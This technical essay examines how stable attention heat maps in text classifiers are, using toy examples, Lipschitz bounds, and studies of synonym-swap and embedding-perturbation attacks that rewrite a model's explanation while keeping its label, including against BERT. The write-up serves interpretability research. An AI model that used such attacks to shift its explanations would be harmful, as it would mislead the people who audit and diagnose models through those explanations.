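The weights are least stable when two tokens share nearly all the attention. With 20 equal weights, no weight can move far, so the JSD stays small, but the slightest perturbation decides which word is darkest. That word changes when another token's score overtakes the leader's. To first order, the shortest perturbation that can do this has length

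$$\frac{s_{(1)} - s_{(2)}}{\lVert g_{(1)} - g_{(2)} \rVert_2}$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$ are the two highest scores and $g_{(1)}$ and $g_{(2)}$ are their gradients with respect to the embeddings. (If the third-ranked score is more sensitive, it may overtake sooner.) This is the same calculation as the distance to the decision boundary, with the gap between scores in place of the margin. The gap is 0.1 in "dull but brilliant", but 4.6 when the two largest weights are 0.98 and 0.01. Random noise mostly cancels out here too, as it does for the logit.

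### Sharper attention makes near-ties worse

The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose training multiplies the attention layer's output by 10, so that the scores in "dull but brilliant" become 20, 0 and 21. The perturbation then raises the score of "dull" by 2 instead of 0.2. The weight of "dull" goes from 0.27 to 0.73, and the JSD is 0.11 instead of 0.0012. If "brilliant" had originally led by 1 instead of 0.1, the scaling would have made the weights more stable. Its lead would have grown to 10, and the perturbation would have reduced that lead to 8, leaving "brilliant" with more than 99.9 percent of the weight.

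Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, use a worst-case bound that grows with the spread of the scores. If the highest and lowest of $T$ scores differ by at most $\delta$ both before and after a perturbation, then

$$\sum_i |\Delta\alpha_i| \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{T} \sum_i |\Delta s_i|$$

For 20 tokens, the factor is 0.14 when the spread is 1 and about 1 when the spread is 3. The factor of 1/2 also holds for these sums of absolute changes, so this bound is tighter only when the spread is below $\ln(T/2)$, which is 2.3 for 20 tokens.

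Ram and colleagues' bound is consistent with the finding that a dominant token is steady, even though a dominant token needs a wide spread of scores. Their bound covers every set of scores within the spread, including sets in which two tokens tie far above the rest, while Yudin and colleagues' bound applies to the weights that the classifier assigned to one particular text.

Top-$k$ attention can narrow the spread by keeping the $k$ highest scores and giving every other token a weight of zero. Keeping two tokens in "dull but brilliant" cuts the spread from 2.1 to 0.1. Ram and colleagues' guarantee for top-$k$ attention requires a clear gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped. Without that gap, a tiny perturbation can change which tokens the classifier keeps. With $k = 1$, "brilliant" starts with all the weight, and raising the score of "dull" to 2.2 moves all of it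 to "dull". The logit drops from +4 to −4, and the JSD reaches its maximum of 0.693.

### When the label moves with the weights

In the formula for the logit, $z = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t$, a small perturbation can change both the contributions $c_t$ and, through the scores, the weights. To first order,

$$\Delta z \approx \underbrace{\sum_t \alpha_t\,\Delta c_t}_{\text{new contributions, old weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \alpha_t\,\Delta s_t\,(c_t - z)}_{\text{new weights, old contributions}}$$

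Changing a token's attention score moves the logit in proportion to $c_t - z$, the gap between the token's contribution and the logit. In "dull but brilliant", "dull" has an attention weight of 0.446 and a contribution of −4, and the logit is 0.19. Raising the score of "dull" by 0.2 lowers the logit by about 0.446 × 0.2 × 4.19, or 0.37. The exact drop is 0.38, which is enough to flip the label, even though the JSD between the old and new attention weights is only 0.0012.

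In "clever and brilliant", the scores are again 2.0, 0 and 2.1, but the contributions are +4, 0 and +4. The logit is 3.76, only 0.24 below the contribution of "clever", so raising that word's score by 0.2 changes the logit by 0.02. Raising the score from 2.0 to 4.0 increases the word's weight from 0.446 to 0.856, but the probability rises only from 0.977 to 0.981. The JSD for this larger change is 0.097, about 80 times as large as in the other sentence, where the label flipped.

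The same kind of calculation produces every combination of stable and unstable labels and attention:

| Sentence | Change | Darkest word | JSD | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever and brilliant | Score of "clever" rises from 2.0 to 2.05 | stays "brilliant" | 0.0001 | 0.977 → 0.977 |
| clever and brilliant | Score of "clever" rises from 2.0 to 4.0 | becomes "clever" | 0.097 | 0.977 → 0.981 |
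| dull but brilliant | Contribution of "brilliant" falls from 4 to 3.5 | stays "brilliant" | 0 | 0.547 → 0.485 |
| dull but brilliant | Score of "dull" rises from 2.0 to 2.2 | becomes "dull" | 0.0012 | 0.547 → 0.453 |
| dull but brilliant | Score of "dull" rises from 2.0 to 4.0 | becomes "dull" | 0.097 | 0.547 → 0.052 |

When attention changes by a JSD of 0.097, one prediction barely changes and another flips. So we can't tell from the JSD alone whether a change in attention mattered to the label. In the fourth row, the JSD is low enough for the attention to count as stable, but the darkest word changes.

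Real classifiers have enough embedding dimensions for the attention weights and the label to change separately. A 20-token text with 300 numbers per embedding has 6,000 components that a perturbation can alter. Holding all 20 attention scores fixed to first order imposes 20 conditions, which leaves at least 5,980 independent directions in which the weights don't change. The logit can usually still change along some of them, so an adversary can search these directions for a perturbation that flips the label without changing the heat map. Holding only the logit fixed imposes one condition, so the weights can move in the remaining 5,999 directions. Whether a small perturbation is enough in either case depends on the gradients in those directions.

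### Very different attention with the same output

Jain and Wallace measured how much the output of trained BiLSTM classifiers depends on the attention weights. They kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights at random 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For the film complaint with "waste" shaded dark, the median change in probability was 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, including some in which one word had most of the weight.

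They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. The search maximised the JSD between the two sets of weights and penalised any TVD above 0.01 in the output. For the film complaint, it found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste", and the probability of "positive" was still 0.01. Across the datasets, the JSD was often close to its maximum of 0.69. Alternatives were only slightly harder to find for texts with one heavily weighted word.

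The equation for the logit helps explain why the search succeeds so often. In a film review of 179 words, the average length in one of the datasets, the weights have to sum to 1 and the logit has to stay the same, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can move. Confident predictions leave even more room. At a probability of 0.01, a TVD limit of 0.01 allows every logit below −3.9, whereas at 0.547 it allows a change of only about 0.04 either way.

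The encoder also makes the tokens' contributions more alike. Jain and Wallace suggest that their recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole text into each hidden state. If most hidden states in a negative review encode that the review is negative, moving weight between them changes the prediction little, as with moving weight between "clever" and "brilliant" in "clever and brilliant".

Hospital notes about diabetes were an exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had the disease, moving the attention did change the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, so moving attention away from them sharply weakens the prediction. When the classifier predicted no diabetes, the search again found very different weights.

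These results show that many heat maps can give the same output, but not that a small embedding perturbation can turn one into another. In "dull but brilliant", weights of 0 for "dull", 0.953 for "but" and 0.047 for "brilliant" give exactly the original logit, with a JSD of 0.50 from the original weights. To produce them, the attention layer would have to score "but" 3.0 above "brilliant" instead of 2.1 below it, and "dull" far below both. A perturbation that changes the scores by a few tenths is too small to produce these weights.

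Wiegreffe and Pinter raise a related objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found.

A stricter test trains a second classifier to match the first one's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible, so the alternative weights come from a working attention layer. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* reports that this worked for text classification but failed for question answering and inference between sentences. The output may constrain attention more tightly in those tasks. The test compares two models on the same text, so it does not measure how one model responds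 to a perturbation.

### Why self-attention has no single stability constant

Each attention score in a transformer depends on two tokens, so perturbing one token changes all the scores in its own distribution and one score in every other token's distribution.

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), Kim and colleagues prove that self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant by considering a token whose vector is 0. All its scores are 0, so it gives every token equal weight, however far apart the other vectors are. As it moves away from 0, its scores separate, and they separate faster if the other vectors are far apart.

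In a simple example, three tokens are represented by the numbers 0, 100 and −100, and the score between two tokens is the product of their numbers. The token at 0 gives each of the three a weight of 1/3, so the weighted sum is 0. If that token moves to 0.01, its scores become about 0, 1 and −1, its weights become 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the weighted sum rises to 57.5. Placing the other two tokens at 1,000 and −1,000 would make the weighted sum change even faster, and this rate has no upper limit.

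Actual transformers don't receive vectors of unlimited length. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the normalisation layers keep every token's vector within some radius $R$ that depends only on those layers' parameters. Within that radius, they prove that the local Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert V \rVert_2 \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert_2^2\, R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

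for a text of $n$ tokens. $V$ is the matrix that produces the value vectors, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. For a given radius, the bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$.

Their formula for the change in a head's output has the same two parts as the change in the toy classifier's logit. If each token vector $x_j$ moves by $\varepsilon_j$, the output for token $i$ changes by

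$$V\sum_j P_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j + V\sum_j P_{ij}\,\Delta s_{ij}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$, $\Delta s_{ij}$ is the change in the corresponding score, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the weighted mean of the token vectors. The left-hand sum passes the perturbation on through the old weights, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the new weights.

The left-hand sum alone can make the combined change in the outputs grow with $\sqrt{n}$, even if no attention weight moves. If 100 tokens all give their full weight to the same token, any change to that token's vector appears in all 100 outputs, and the combined change is $\sqrt{100}$, or 10, times as long as the change in a single output.

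Castin and colleagues compared the bound with measurements on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. They recorded the vectors entering individual attention layers of BERT and GPT-2 and computed each layer's local Lipschitz constant at those vectors. On ordinary text in BERT, the constant grew roughly with $n^{1/4}$, so a layer was about twice as sensitive on a passage 16 times as long. On vectors they constructed to be unstable, it grew with $\sqrt{n}$, which would make the layer four times as sensitive for the same increase in length. In pre-trained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew even faster, apparently because longer passages had larger token vectors.

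Length alone doesn't make a text unstable. Castin and colleagues show that if all the token vectors are identical and $V$ is the identity matrix, the local constant is 1 for any $n$. The weighted mean then equals every token vector, so the right-hand sum is zero.

### How the attention pattern affects sensitivity

Castin and colleagues' bound does not use the actual attention weights. Yudin and colleagues include them:

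$$\lVert V \rVert_2 \left( \lVert P \rVert_2 + 2\,\lVert X \rVert_2^2\, \lVert A \rVert_2 \max_i m_i \right)$$

$X$ is the matrix of token vectors, $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $m_i$ is the softmax response for token $i$'s distribution, which is about 0.5 when two tokens tie and close to 0 when one token dominates. The bound uses the largest $m_i$, so a near-tie in one token's distribution is enough to make the bound large, even if the other distributions are steady.

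A dominant token can also make the output more sensitive. $\lVert P \rVert_2$ is 1 when every token spreads its attention evenly, but $\sqrt{n}$ when all the tokens attend to the same one. In that case the weights are very stable, but the output depends heavily on that single token's vector.

Yudin and colleagues tested the bound on a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches and treats them as tokens. Over 5,000 images with a sequence length of 196, it was tighter than earlier bounds in every layer and head. Nothing guarantees a similar advantage on text, and in the worst case the bound grows in proportion to $n$, faster than the $\sqrt{n}$ growth of Castin and colleagues' bound. Both improve on a 2024 bound from *Specformer*, listed by Luo and colleagues, which contains the factor $n(n+1)$. Going from 20 to 200 tokens multiplies that factor by about 96 and $\sqrt{n}$ by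 about 3.

All these bounds describe the worst direction. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* instead analyses random noise in one attention layer with many dimensions, and finds that its effect depends on how the layer compares tokens. If the query and key matrices combine into the identity matrix, each token attends almost entirely to itself. The noise doesn't change this pattern, so the agreement between the clean and noisy outputs falls only in proportion to the correlation $\rho$ between the clean and noisy inputs. The same holds if the combined matrix is a certain kind of random low-rank matrix.

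If the combined matrix is fully random, each token attends to a single token chosen at random. The noise can change which token that is, so the agreement is also multiplied by the probability that the pattern stays the same. With $\rho = 0.9$, the scores before and after the noise have a correlation of 0.81, because the noise affects both the query and the key. With two tokens to choose from, the choice stays the same 80 percent of the time, and the agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.72. With more tokens, the agreement falls further, because more of them can overtake the one that had the highest score.

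This analysis models an untrained layer without the residual connections and normalisation of an actual transformer. The same work also used gradients to measure each token's influence on the output in trained models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B) on sequences of 256 tokens. Only five to ten tokens had an influence of at least a tenth of the total, and the first and last tokens consistently had the most. A stability test that perturbs one token can therefore give very different results depending on the token.

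### Synonym swaps that change the explanation but not the label

Ivankay and colleagues tested trained classifiers by changing the text itself. Their attack blanks out each word separately to find the words whose removal changes the explanation most. Starting with those, it tries up to 15 synonyms for each, all with the same part of speech. It keeps the synonym that most lowers the Pearson correlation between the old and new importance scores, if the label stays the same. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs and explanations, not its gradients.

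The experiments covered five datasets of news and reviews and six kinds of classifier, with up to 40 percent of the words replaced. The explanations came from two gradient-based methods and, where the classifier had attention, from the attention weights. The attack lowered the correlation in every case, by much more than random synonym swaps. The choice of synonym mattered most. Choosing the best synonyms for randomly ordered words worked almost as well as the full attack, while putting random synonyms in the most important positions did little better than fully random swaps.

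Swaps chosen for one classifier also disturbed the explanations of others. With about a tenth of the words changed, some of these transferred attacks lowered the correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random swaps did. So the attack doesn't depend entirely on features specific to one model, although attacking the target directly was more effective.

Some of the swaps change the meaning. Ivankay and colleagues report that their program's most frequent replacements include "whopping" for "great", "wicked" for "bad" and "Goldman" for "Reuters". A changed explanation after such a swap is weak evidence of instability, even if the label stays the same. The results also don't show how attention changes very close to the original text, because synonym swaps make large changes to the embeddings.

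None of the six kinds of classifier had clearly more stable gradient-based explanations than the others. The attention weights of the transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) were more stable than the other explanations, including the attention weights of an LSTM with a single attention layer. Ivankay and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that many transformer heads give much of their weight to the markers at the start and end of the text, which the attack never replaces. Like any dominant token, a marker with most of the weight would keep that weight steady. It would also keep Pearson's correlation high even when the weights of the actual words changed.

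Stability also varied within BERT. Ivankay and colleagues attacked each of its 144 heads separately, because changes in different heads would have averaged out if the heads were attacked together. With up to a fifth of the words replaced, heads in later layers were generally less stable than heads in earlier ones, while heads in the same layer were about equally stable. We would expect this if the perturbation spreads. At the first layer, at least four-fifths of the words still have their original embeddings, but after several rounds of attention every token's vector contains some information from the replaced words. A heat map built from the last layer, like the one Chen and colleagues made for surgical risk, may therefore use some of the model's least stable weights.

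## Should an explanation stay the same when the input barely changes?

The synonym swaps that Ivankay and colleagues found could rearrange a classifier's heat map and leave its label alone. Researchers disagree about whether such a result counts against the explanation, against the classifier, or against neither. The argument that something is wrong has four premises:

1. Developers offer the attention weights as the reason for the label.
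2. The perturbation leaves the meaning of the text unchanged.
3. If the classifier processes two inputs in the same way, a faithful explanation is the same for both.
4. An explanation that noise can rewrite is no use for diagnosis, auditing or trust.

If all four are true, a heat map that shifts under a tiny perturbation is unfaithful or useless even when every label is correct. Stable explanations are then a separate goal from stable labels.

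### The case for stable explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that similar inputs should give similar explanations. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the best-known example of why this matters. A network labels a pathology image malignant, and its heat map marks one region. A doctor might take a biopsy there, or look for the same feature in other patients. But if an image that looks identical gets the same label and its heat map marks a different region, the doctor has no reason to prefer either region. An attacker could also shift the marked region on purpose, which would be hard to detect because the label stays the same.

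Ghorbani and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for image classifiers. Writing $I(x)$ for the heat map and $D$ for a measure of the difference between two heat maps, their attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) = \hat{y}(x)$$

The attack takes 300 gradient steps and, among the resulting images that keep the original label, selects the one whose heat map differs most from the original. The tests covered 512 photographs and three explanation methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. When every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, the heat maps from before and after the change shared less than 30 percent of their 1,000 most important pixels. The attack altered the heat maps more than random changes of the same size did. In one photograph,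 it shifted the heat map from a truck to a cloud above, although the classifier still labelled the truck correctly.

In a very simple network, the input direction that changes the heat map fastest is also the one that changes the prediction fastest, but in deeper networks the two directions can be at right angles. A classifier with a stable label may therefore still have an unstable heat map, which is the main reason for treating label stability and heat map stability separately.

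Jacovi and Goldberg give a more formal version of premise 3, which they call the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They found that many published tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption, but they leave open whether it is true. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They add that the assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because one pair of inputs can disprove faithfulness, while a proof would have to cover a huge number of inputs.

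Hu and colleagues apply the demand to attention weights by measuring the JSD between attention distributions when they add noise to the embeddings, swap a word, or train with a different random seed. The seed test requires more than premise 3 because two seeds produce two classifiers. It also assumes that models with the same predictions have the same reasoning. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, because two models can behave identically and still rely on very different mechanisms, one sound and the other brittle.

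Lee and colleagues nevertheless want stable explanations, because they would like to use them to evaluate models, for instance to catch a model that gets the right answer from a spurious cue. A method can do this only if it finds the same mechanism on every run and under small perturbations. Otherwise the finding may be noise. They rate four families of methods on whether the methods' claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and only attention fails all three criteria.

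### Are attention weights the reason for the label?

Developers do what Premise 1 describes, but the objection is that they shouldn't. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 paper by Serrano and Smith both among those that cast doubt on attention as a faithful explanation and among those that use erasure tests. An erasure test deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, those words can't have mattered as much as the heat map implies.

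The toy classifier shows how a heavily weighted word can fail this test. Let $z_{\setminus t}$ be the logit after erasing token $t$, with the other hidden states unchanged and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1. The original logit is a weighted average of $c_t$, the token's contribution, and $z_{\setminus t}$, so

$$z - z_{\setminus t} = \alpha_t\,(c_t - z_{\setminus t})$$

"Brilliant" has an attention weight of 0.493 in both "dull but brilliant" and "clever and brilliant". Erasing it from the first sentence lowers the logit from 0.19 to −3.52 and flips the label. Erasing it from the second lowers the logit only from 3.76 to 3.52, and the probability of "positive" from 0.977 to 0.971. The effect of erasing a word depends on two factors, and the heat map shows only one of them, the attention weight.

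"Brilliant" may still have contributed to the second prediction, since "clever" could be enough to produce the same prediction when "brilliant" is erased. An erasure test can't distinguish a redundant word from one the classifier ignored.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the critics that the answer varies. They trained classifiers to imitate an existing one while producing different attention, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, and this gave them counterexamples to faithfulness. The same approach also showed that some attention maps carry useful information about the model's behaviour. Whether a heat map is faithful enough may therefore depend on the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's view allows for this because it treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can be graded separately for each model, task, or even region of the input space.

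Premise 1 then holds to some degree, and more so for a classifier with a single attention layer than for BERT with its 144 heads. Where it fails, making the heat map more stable could do harm, because users could trust it more even though it is wrong about the classifier. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the properties that researchers want explanations to have, states that users expect stable explanations and trust them more.

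### Who decides that two inputs are similar?

Embedding noise satisfies premise 2 because the user's text doesn't change. Word swaps often don't satisfy it, as when "Reuters" was replaced with "Goldman". Even when the meaning is unchanged, the argument needs the inputs to be similar in two senses. The classifier must process them in the same way (premise 3), and they must look the same to a person (premise 4).

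Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that a user's sense of how similar two inputs are depends on what the user knows and expects, and that the model may measure similarity quite differently. Some explanations seem unstable to users because of this difference.

Subhash and colleagues describe a stability measure, proposed by Agarwal and colleagues in 2022, that divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the model's internal representation. If an attack leaves the text looking the same but transforms the representation, this measure doesn't penalise the explanation for changing. That is fairer to the explanation method, but a user who sees only the text can't tell when the representation has changed. Even when the score is low, a doctor could get different explanations for two images that look identical.

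### The label can stay the same while the computation changes

Premise 3 is close to a definition of faithfulness, and few people would deny it as worded, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to show that the classifier processed two inputs the same way, and the usual evidence is that it gave them the same label.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a changed explanation with an unchanged label is too little evidence to fault the explanation method. The model's reasoning may really have changed, and the paper calls the mistake of overlooking this "Logic Trap 3". Neural networks are known to react sharply to changes that people barely notice. The label shows only which of a few classes the model chose, and with two classes even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. It is therefore unsurprising that attackers keep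 finding pairs of inputs with the same label and different explanations.

To test this, Ju and colleagues needed to see a model's reasoning without relying on the explanation methods in dispute, so they built a two-part classifier. An extractor picks some of the words, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. If the extractor picks different words, the label is based on different information. On SST-2 review sentences, the extractor picked 20 percent of the words and the classifier reached 85.6 percent accuracy. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the extractor picked 40 percent and the classifier reached about 66 percent.

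They then adapted TextFooler to find synonym swaps that kept the label but made the extractor's choices overlap as little as possible with its original ones. They scored the overlap from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical choices), counting a synonym as the same word. On SST-2, replacing a tenth of the words gave an average overlap of 0.32, and 31.8 percent of sentences had no overlap. Replacing a fifth lowered the average to 0.18 and raised the share with no overlap to 50.5 percent. On MNLI the overlap was higher, between 0.37 and 0.52.

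An ordinary classifier's reasoning probably changes less often than these numbers suggest. The attack searched for the worst swaps, and an extractor that must either keep or drop each word can select entirely different words after a tiny change in its scores. A 20-word review with six negative words also has many equally good sets of four. A heat map is about words, so a faithful one would have to change here, even if picking "dreary" once and "clumsy" the next time counts as the same reasoning applied to different words. The experiment does show that the same label for nearly the same text can rest on entirely different evidence, which is the premise the objection depends on.

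The toy classifier does the same thing without an attack program when the attention score of "clever" in "clever and brilliant" rises from 2.0 to 4.0.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.977 | 0.981 |
| Weight of "clever" | 0.446 | 0.856 |
| Fall in logit if "clever" is erased | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Weight of "brilliant" | 0.493 | 0.128 |
| Fall in logit if "brilliant" is erased | 0.24 | 0.01 |

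Suppose a small change to the embeddings barely moves the prediction, but the classifier now relies on "clever" and no longer needs "brilliant". A heat map that stayed the same would be wrong, because it would not show that the prediction now depends on a different word.

Unlike explanation methods such as LIME, which draws random samples and can give two different explanations of the same input, attention weights are part of the classifier's own computation. If the classifier is fixed, they can't change unless that computation changes. Ghorbani and colleagues concede a related point about gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the network is at a given input. The map is correct for both the original image and the perturbed one. They conclude that the network is fragile and that their attack doesn't show the explanation method is broken.

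### A decision tree with a threshold at 3

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) use a decision tree as a counterexample in *EXSUM*. The tree first checks whether the second feature is above or below 3. Two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The tree sends them down different branches, where it is likely to check different features, so correct explanations of the two decisions should differ.

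To put numbers on this, suppose that the tree screens loan applications and that the second feature is years in the current job. Below 3 years the tree goes on to check debts, and above 3 years it checks income. It refuses both applicants, one because of debts and the other because of income. If an explanation gives equal weight to each feature that the tree checked, in the order debts, years, income, the two explanations are

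$$(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The two explanations are 0.71 apart and the inputs are 0.02 apart, so the ratio in the local Lipschitz constant is 35. With inputs of 2.9999 and 3.0001, the ratio is over 3,500, and it has no upper limit. The explanations are extremely unstable by this measure, but each is exactly right about the decision it explains. Averaging them would give a smoother result of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, but each applicant's explanation would then include a check that the tree never made for them.

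Zhou and colleagues still see some value in stability. They treat it as part of understandability and accept that it can conflict with correctness. Explanations that change slowly are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct, because people can find patterns in them.

The example only partly applies to embedding noise. Real applicants can have 2.99 or 3.01 years in a job, and a lender may have good reason to draw a line between them. After a small perturbation, a word's embedding is still far from that of any other word, and nothing in the task could justify a sharp boundary so close to the original. If the classifier has one there, a faithful explanation will reflect it, but the boundary is a defect. A good classifier should, however, react sharply when "better" is replaced with "worse".

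### Requiring more than the same label

One reply to Ju and colleagues is to tighten the condition. Yin and colleagues' stability test counts a changed explanation only if the predicted probability has barely moved. This excludes pairs where the label stays the same but confidence drops a lot. It would still count the change in "clever and brilliant", where the probability moved by 0.004, because a single probability doesn't determine the weights of 20 words.

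Ju and colleagues suggest two remedies. Testers could make the model more robust before the test, for instance by adversarial training, so that it is more likely to process similar texts in similar ways. They could also leave out low-confidence predictions, since Ju and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning is more random when its confidence is low. This second remedy is less reliable than it sounds, because a confident prediction can lie very close to the decision boundary.

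A better reply drops the word "reasoning" and compares rates of change. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large at some point nearby. The idea is simple for an explanation that predicts how far the logit will fall when a certain word is erased. Suppose a tiny perturbation changes the predicted fall from 2.5 to 0.5, while the actual fall changes by no more than 0.2. The errors before and after must then differ by at least 1.8, so one of them is at least 0.9. In general,

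$$\text{larger error} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{change in prediction} - \text{change in behaviour}}{2}$$

We can use this version of premise 3 without relying on the label or on any theory of what the model is doing, but only if the explanation implies a definite prediction about the model's behaviour. An attention heat map implies one only after someone has specified how to read it.

### Smoothing the classifier or the explanation

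If a classifier really is erratic, many researchers conclude that the classifier should change. An explanation can't be both faithful and stable when small changes in the input sharply change the classifier's behavior. Subhash and colleagues call this trade-off between faithfulness and stability inevitable, and they credit Tan and Tian (2023) with a proof that robust models produce more robust explanations than non-robust ones. On this view, making the explanation of a non-robust model more stable makes it less faithful, and the way to avoid that loss is to smooth the model.

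Making an explanation more stable must make it less faithful only when the explanation is no more erratic than the model. Raw gradients are often noisier than the model they come from. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over noisy copies of images, including handwritten digits. This improved both stability and faithfulness for most of their methods and image sets, although the gain in faithfulness was sometimes tiny. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet photographs, averaging cut max-sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.48 but infidelity only from 0.24 to 0.23. They recommend modest smoothing and use infidelity to judge when it has gone too far.

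Averaging is harder to defend for attention weights, because the averaged weights are not the ones the classifier used on the user's text. If half the noisy copies gave nearly all the weight to "dull" and half to "brilliant", the average would show an even split that occurred in none of them. The average could still be useful as a description of the neighbourhood if the developer labels it as one.

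### Diagnosis, audit and trust

The fourth premise is based on how people use explanations. Subhash and colleagues note that users often assume an explanation also applies to inputs they see as similar, and may make a bad decision if it doesn't. Bove and colleagues add that users who notice the instability may reject the whole system or take it as proof that the model is unfair.

For text classifiers, the danger of an attacker moving the heat map applies mainly to word swaps, because nobody can type a perturbed embedding.

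Instability can also be informative. Bove and colleagues describe proposals to measure it and show it to the user as a kind of uncertainty. If the two adjectives in "dull but brilliant" have almost equal weight, a user learns more from being told that either could come out darkest than from a heat map that hides the tie. A developer investigating a wrong prediction also needs to know what the classifier did on that exact text, even if it would have treated a slightly different text very differently. So premise 4 is too strong as stated, because an unstable explanation can help explain the result for a single input, though it isn't a sound basis for decisions about others.

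An explanation that is stable near one text does not necessarily generalise to others. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with a RoBERTa sentiment classifier that is 95.6 percent accurate. In one review, SHAP gives the word "memorable" an importance of 0.479 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 3.1 percent of words more positive than "memorable" have an importance at least that high, though a reader might expect all of them to. To be right about 90 percent of the time, the reader would have to predict a range from −0.01 to 1, which is almost uninformative. Even common function words such as "the" have an importance within 0.05 of zero only 64 percent of the time. These failures come from differences between texts, not from noise, so a heat map could pass every test with small perturbations and still mislead readers in this way.

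Lee and colleagues illustrate a similar problem for auditors with a translation model. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor", and an auditor wants to know whether the model chose the masculine form because of the profession. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine form might respond to doctors or to males, but the two explanations agree on texts like the training data, so both pass any stability test there. Only a text that separates them, such as one about a man with another job, can show whether the model is biased.

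Lee and colleagues expect robust explanations to help uncover faithful ones, and cite Yin and colleagues in support. But in Yin and colleagues' results, LIME did best on comprehensiveness for SST-2 and poorly on stability, so the evidence for a general link is weak.

### Uniform attention is perfectly stable

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect stability score. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a heat map that assigns every word an importance of zero, which they call trivially easy to understand and completely wrong. Their opposite extreme is a literal trace of the model's computation, which is as correct as possible but almost impossible to understand.

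Faithfulness measures catch the all-zero map easily. Since it predicts that nothing will happen when the input changes, its infidelity is simply the average squared change in the output:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)^2\right]$$

where $I$ is now the change made to the input and $f$ the model's output. In "dull but brilliant", erasing "dull" raises the logit by 3.38, erasing "brilliant" lowers it by 3.71, and erasing "but" changes it by 0.01. Over these three erasures the infidelity is 8.4. It would be zero only for a classifier that ignored its input.

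A classifier that really does use uniform attention is a harder case, because its heat map is perfectly stable and also records the weights accurately. With weights of one third each, "clever and brilliant" has a logit of 2.67 and a probability of 0.935, so the classifier still works. The words now differ only in their contributions, which the heat map doesn't show. A training method that rewarded only stable attention and accurate labels could produce such a classifier. Guarding against this requires a separate check that the dark words matter more than the light ones.

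The second half of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption, which the argument for stability tends to leave out, is that dissimilar decisions should have dissimilar explanations. Uniform attention fails this completely, and ordinary attention failed it when a lower contribution from "brilliant" flipped the label of "dull but brilliant" without changing any attention weight. Subhash and colleagues raise the same problem with strict limits on the local Lipschitz constant, which make the explanation insensitive to every small perturbation, including those that change the prediction.

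### Faithful by which measure?

Subhash and colleagues recommend making explanations as stable as possible subject to a constraint on faithfulness. With the measures of Yeh and colleagues, for an explanation method $\Phi$, that means

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{infidelity}(\Phi) \le c$$

This rules out the all-zero map and allows the decision tree's abrupt explanations. But the answer depends on which measure of faithfulness the constraint uses, and different measures give conflicting results.

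Ju and colleagues show how easily the choice of test can determine which explanation method scores best. They compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. For each method, they altered the 20 percent of words it ranked highest and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability, counting a larger fall as better. In the third version of the test, they kept the top words and replaced the unimportant ones with padding, and again counted a higher score as better.

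| Explanation method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced | Other words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
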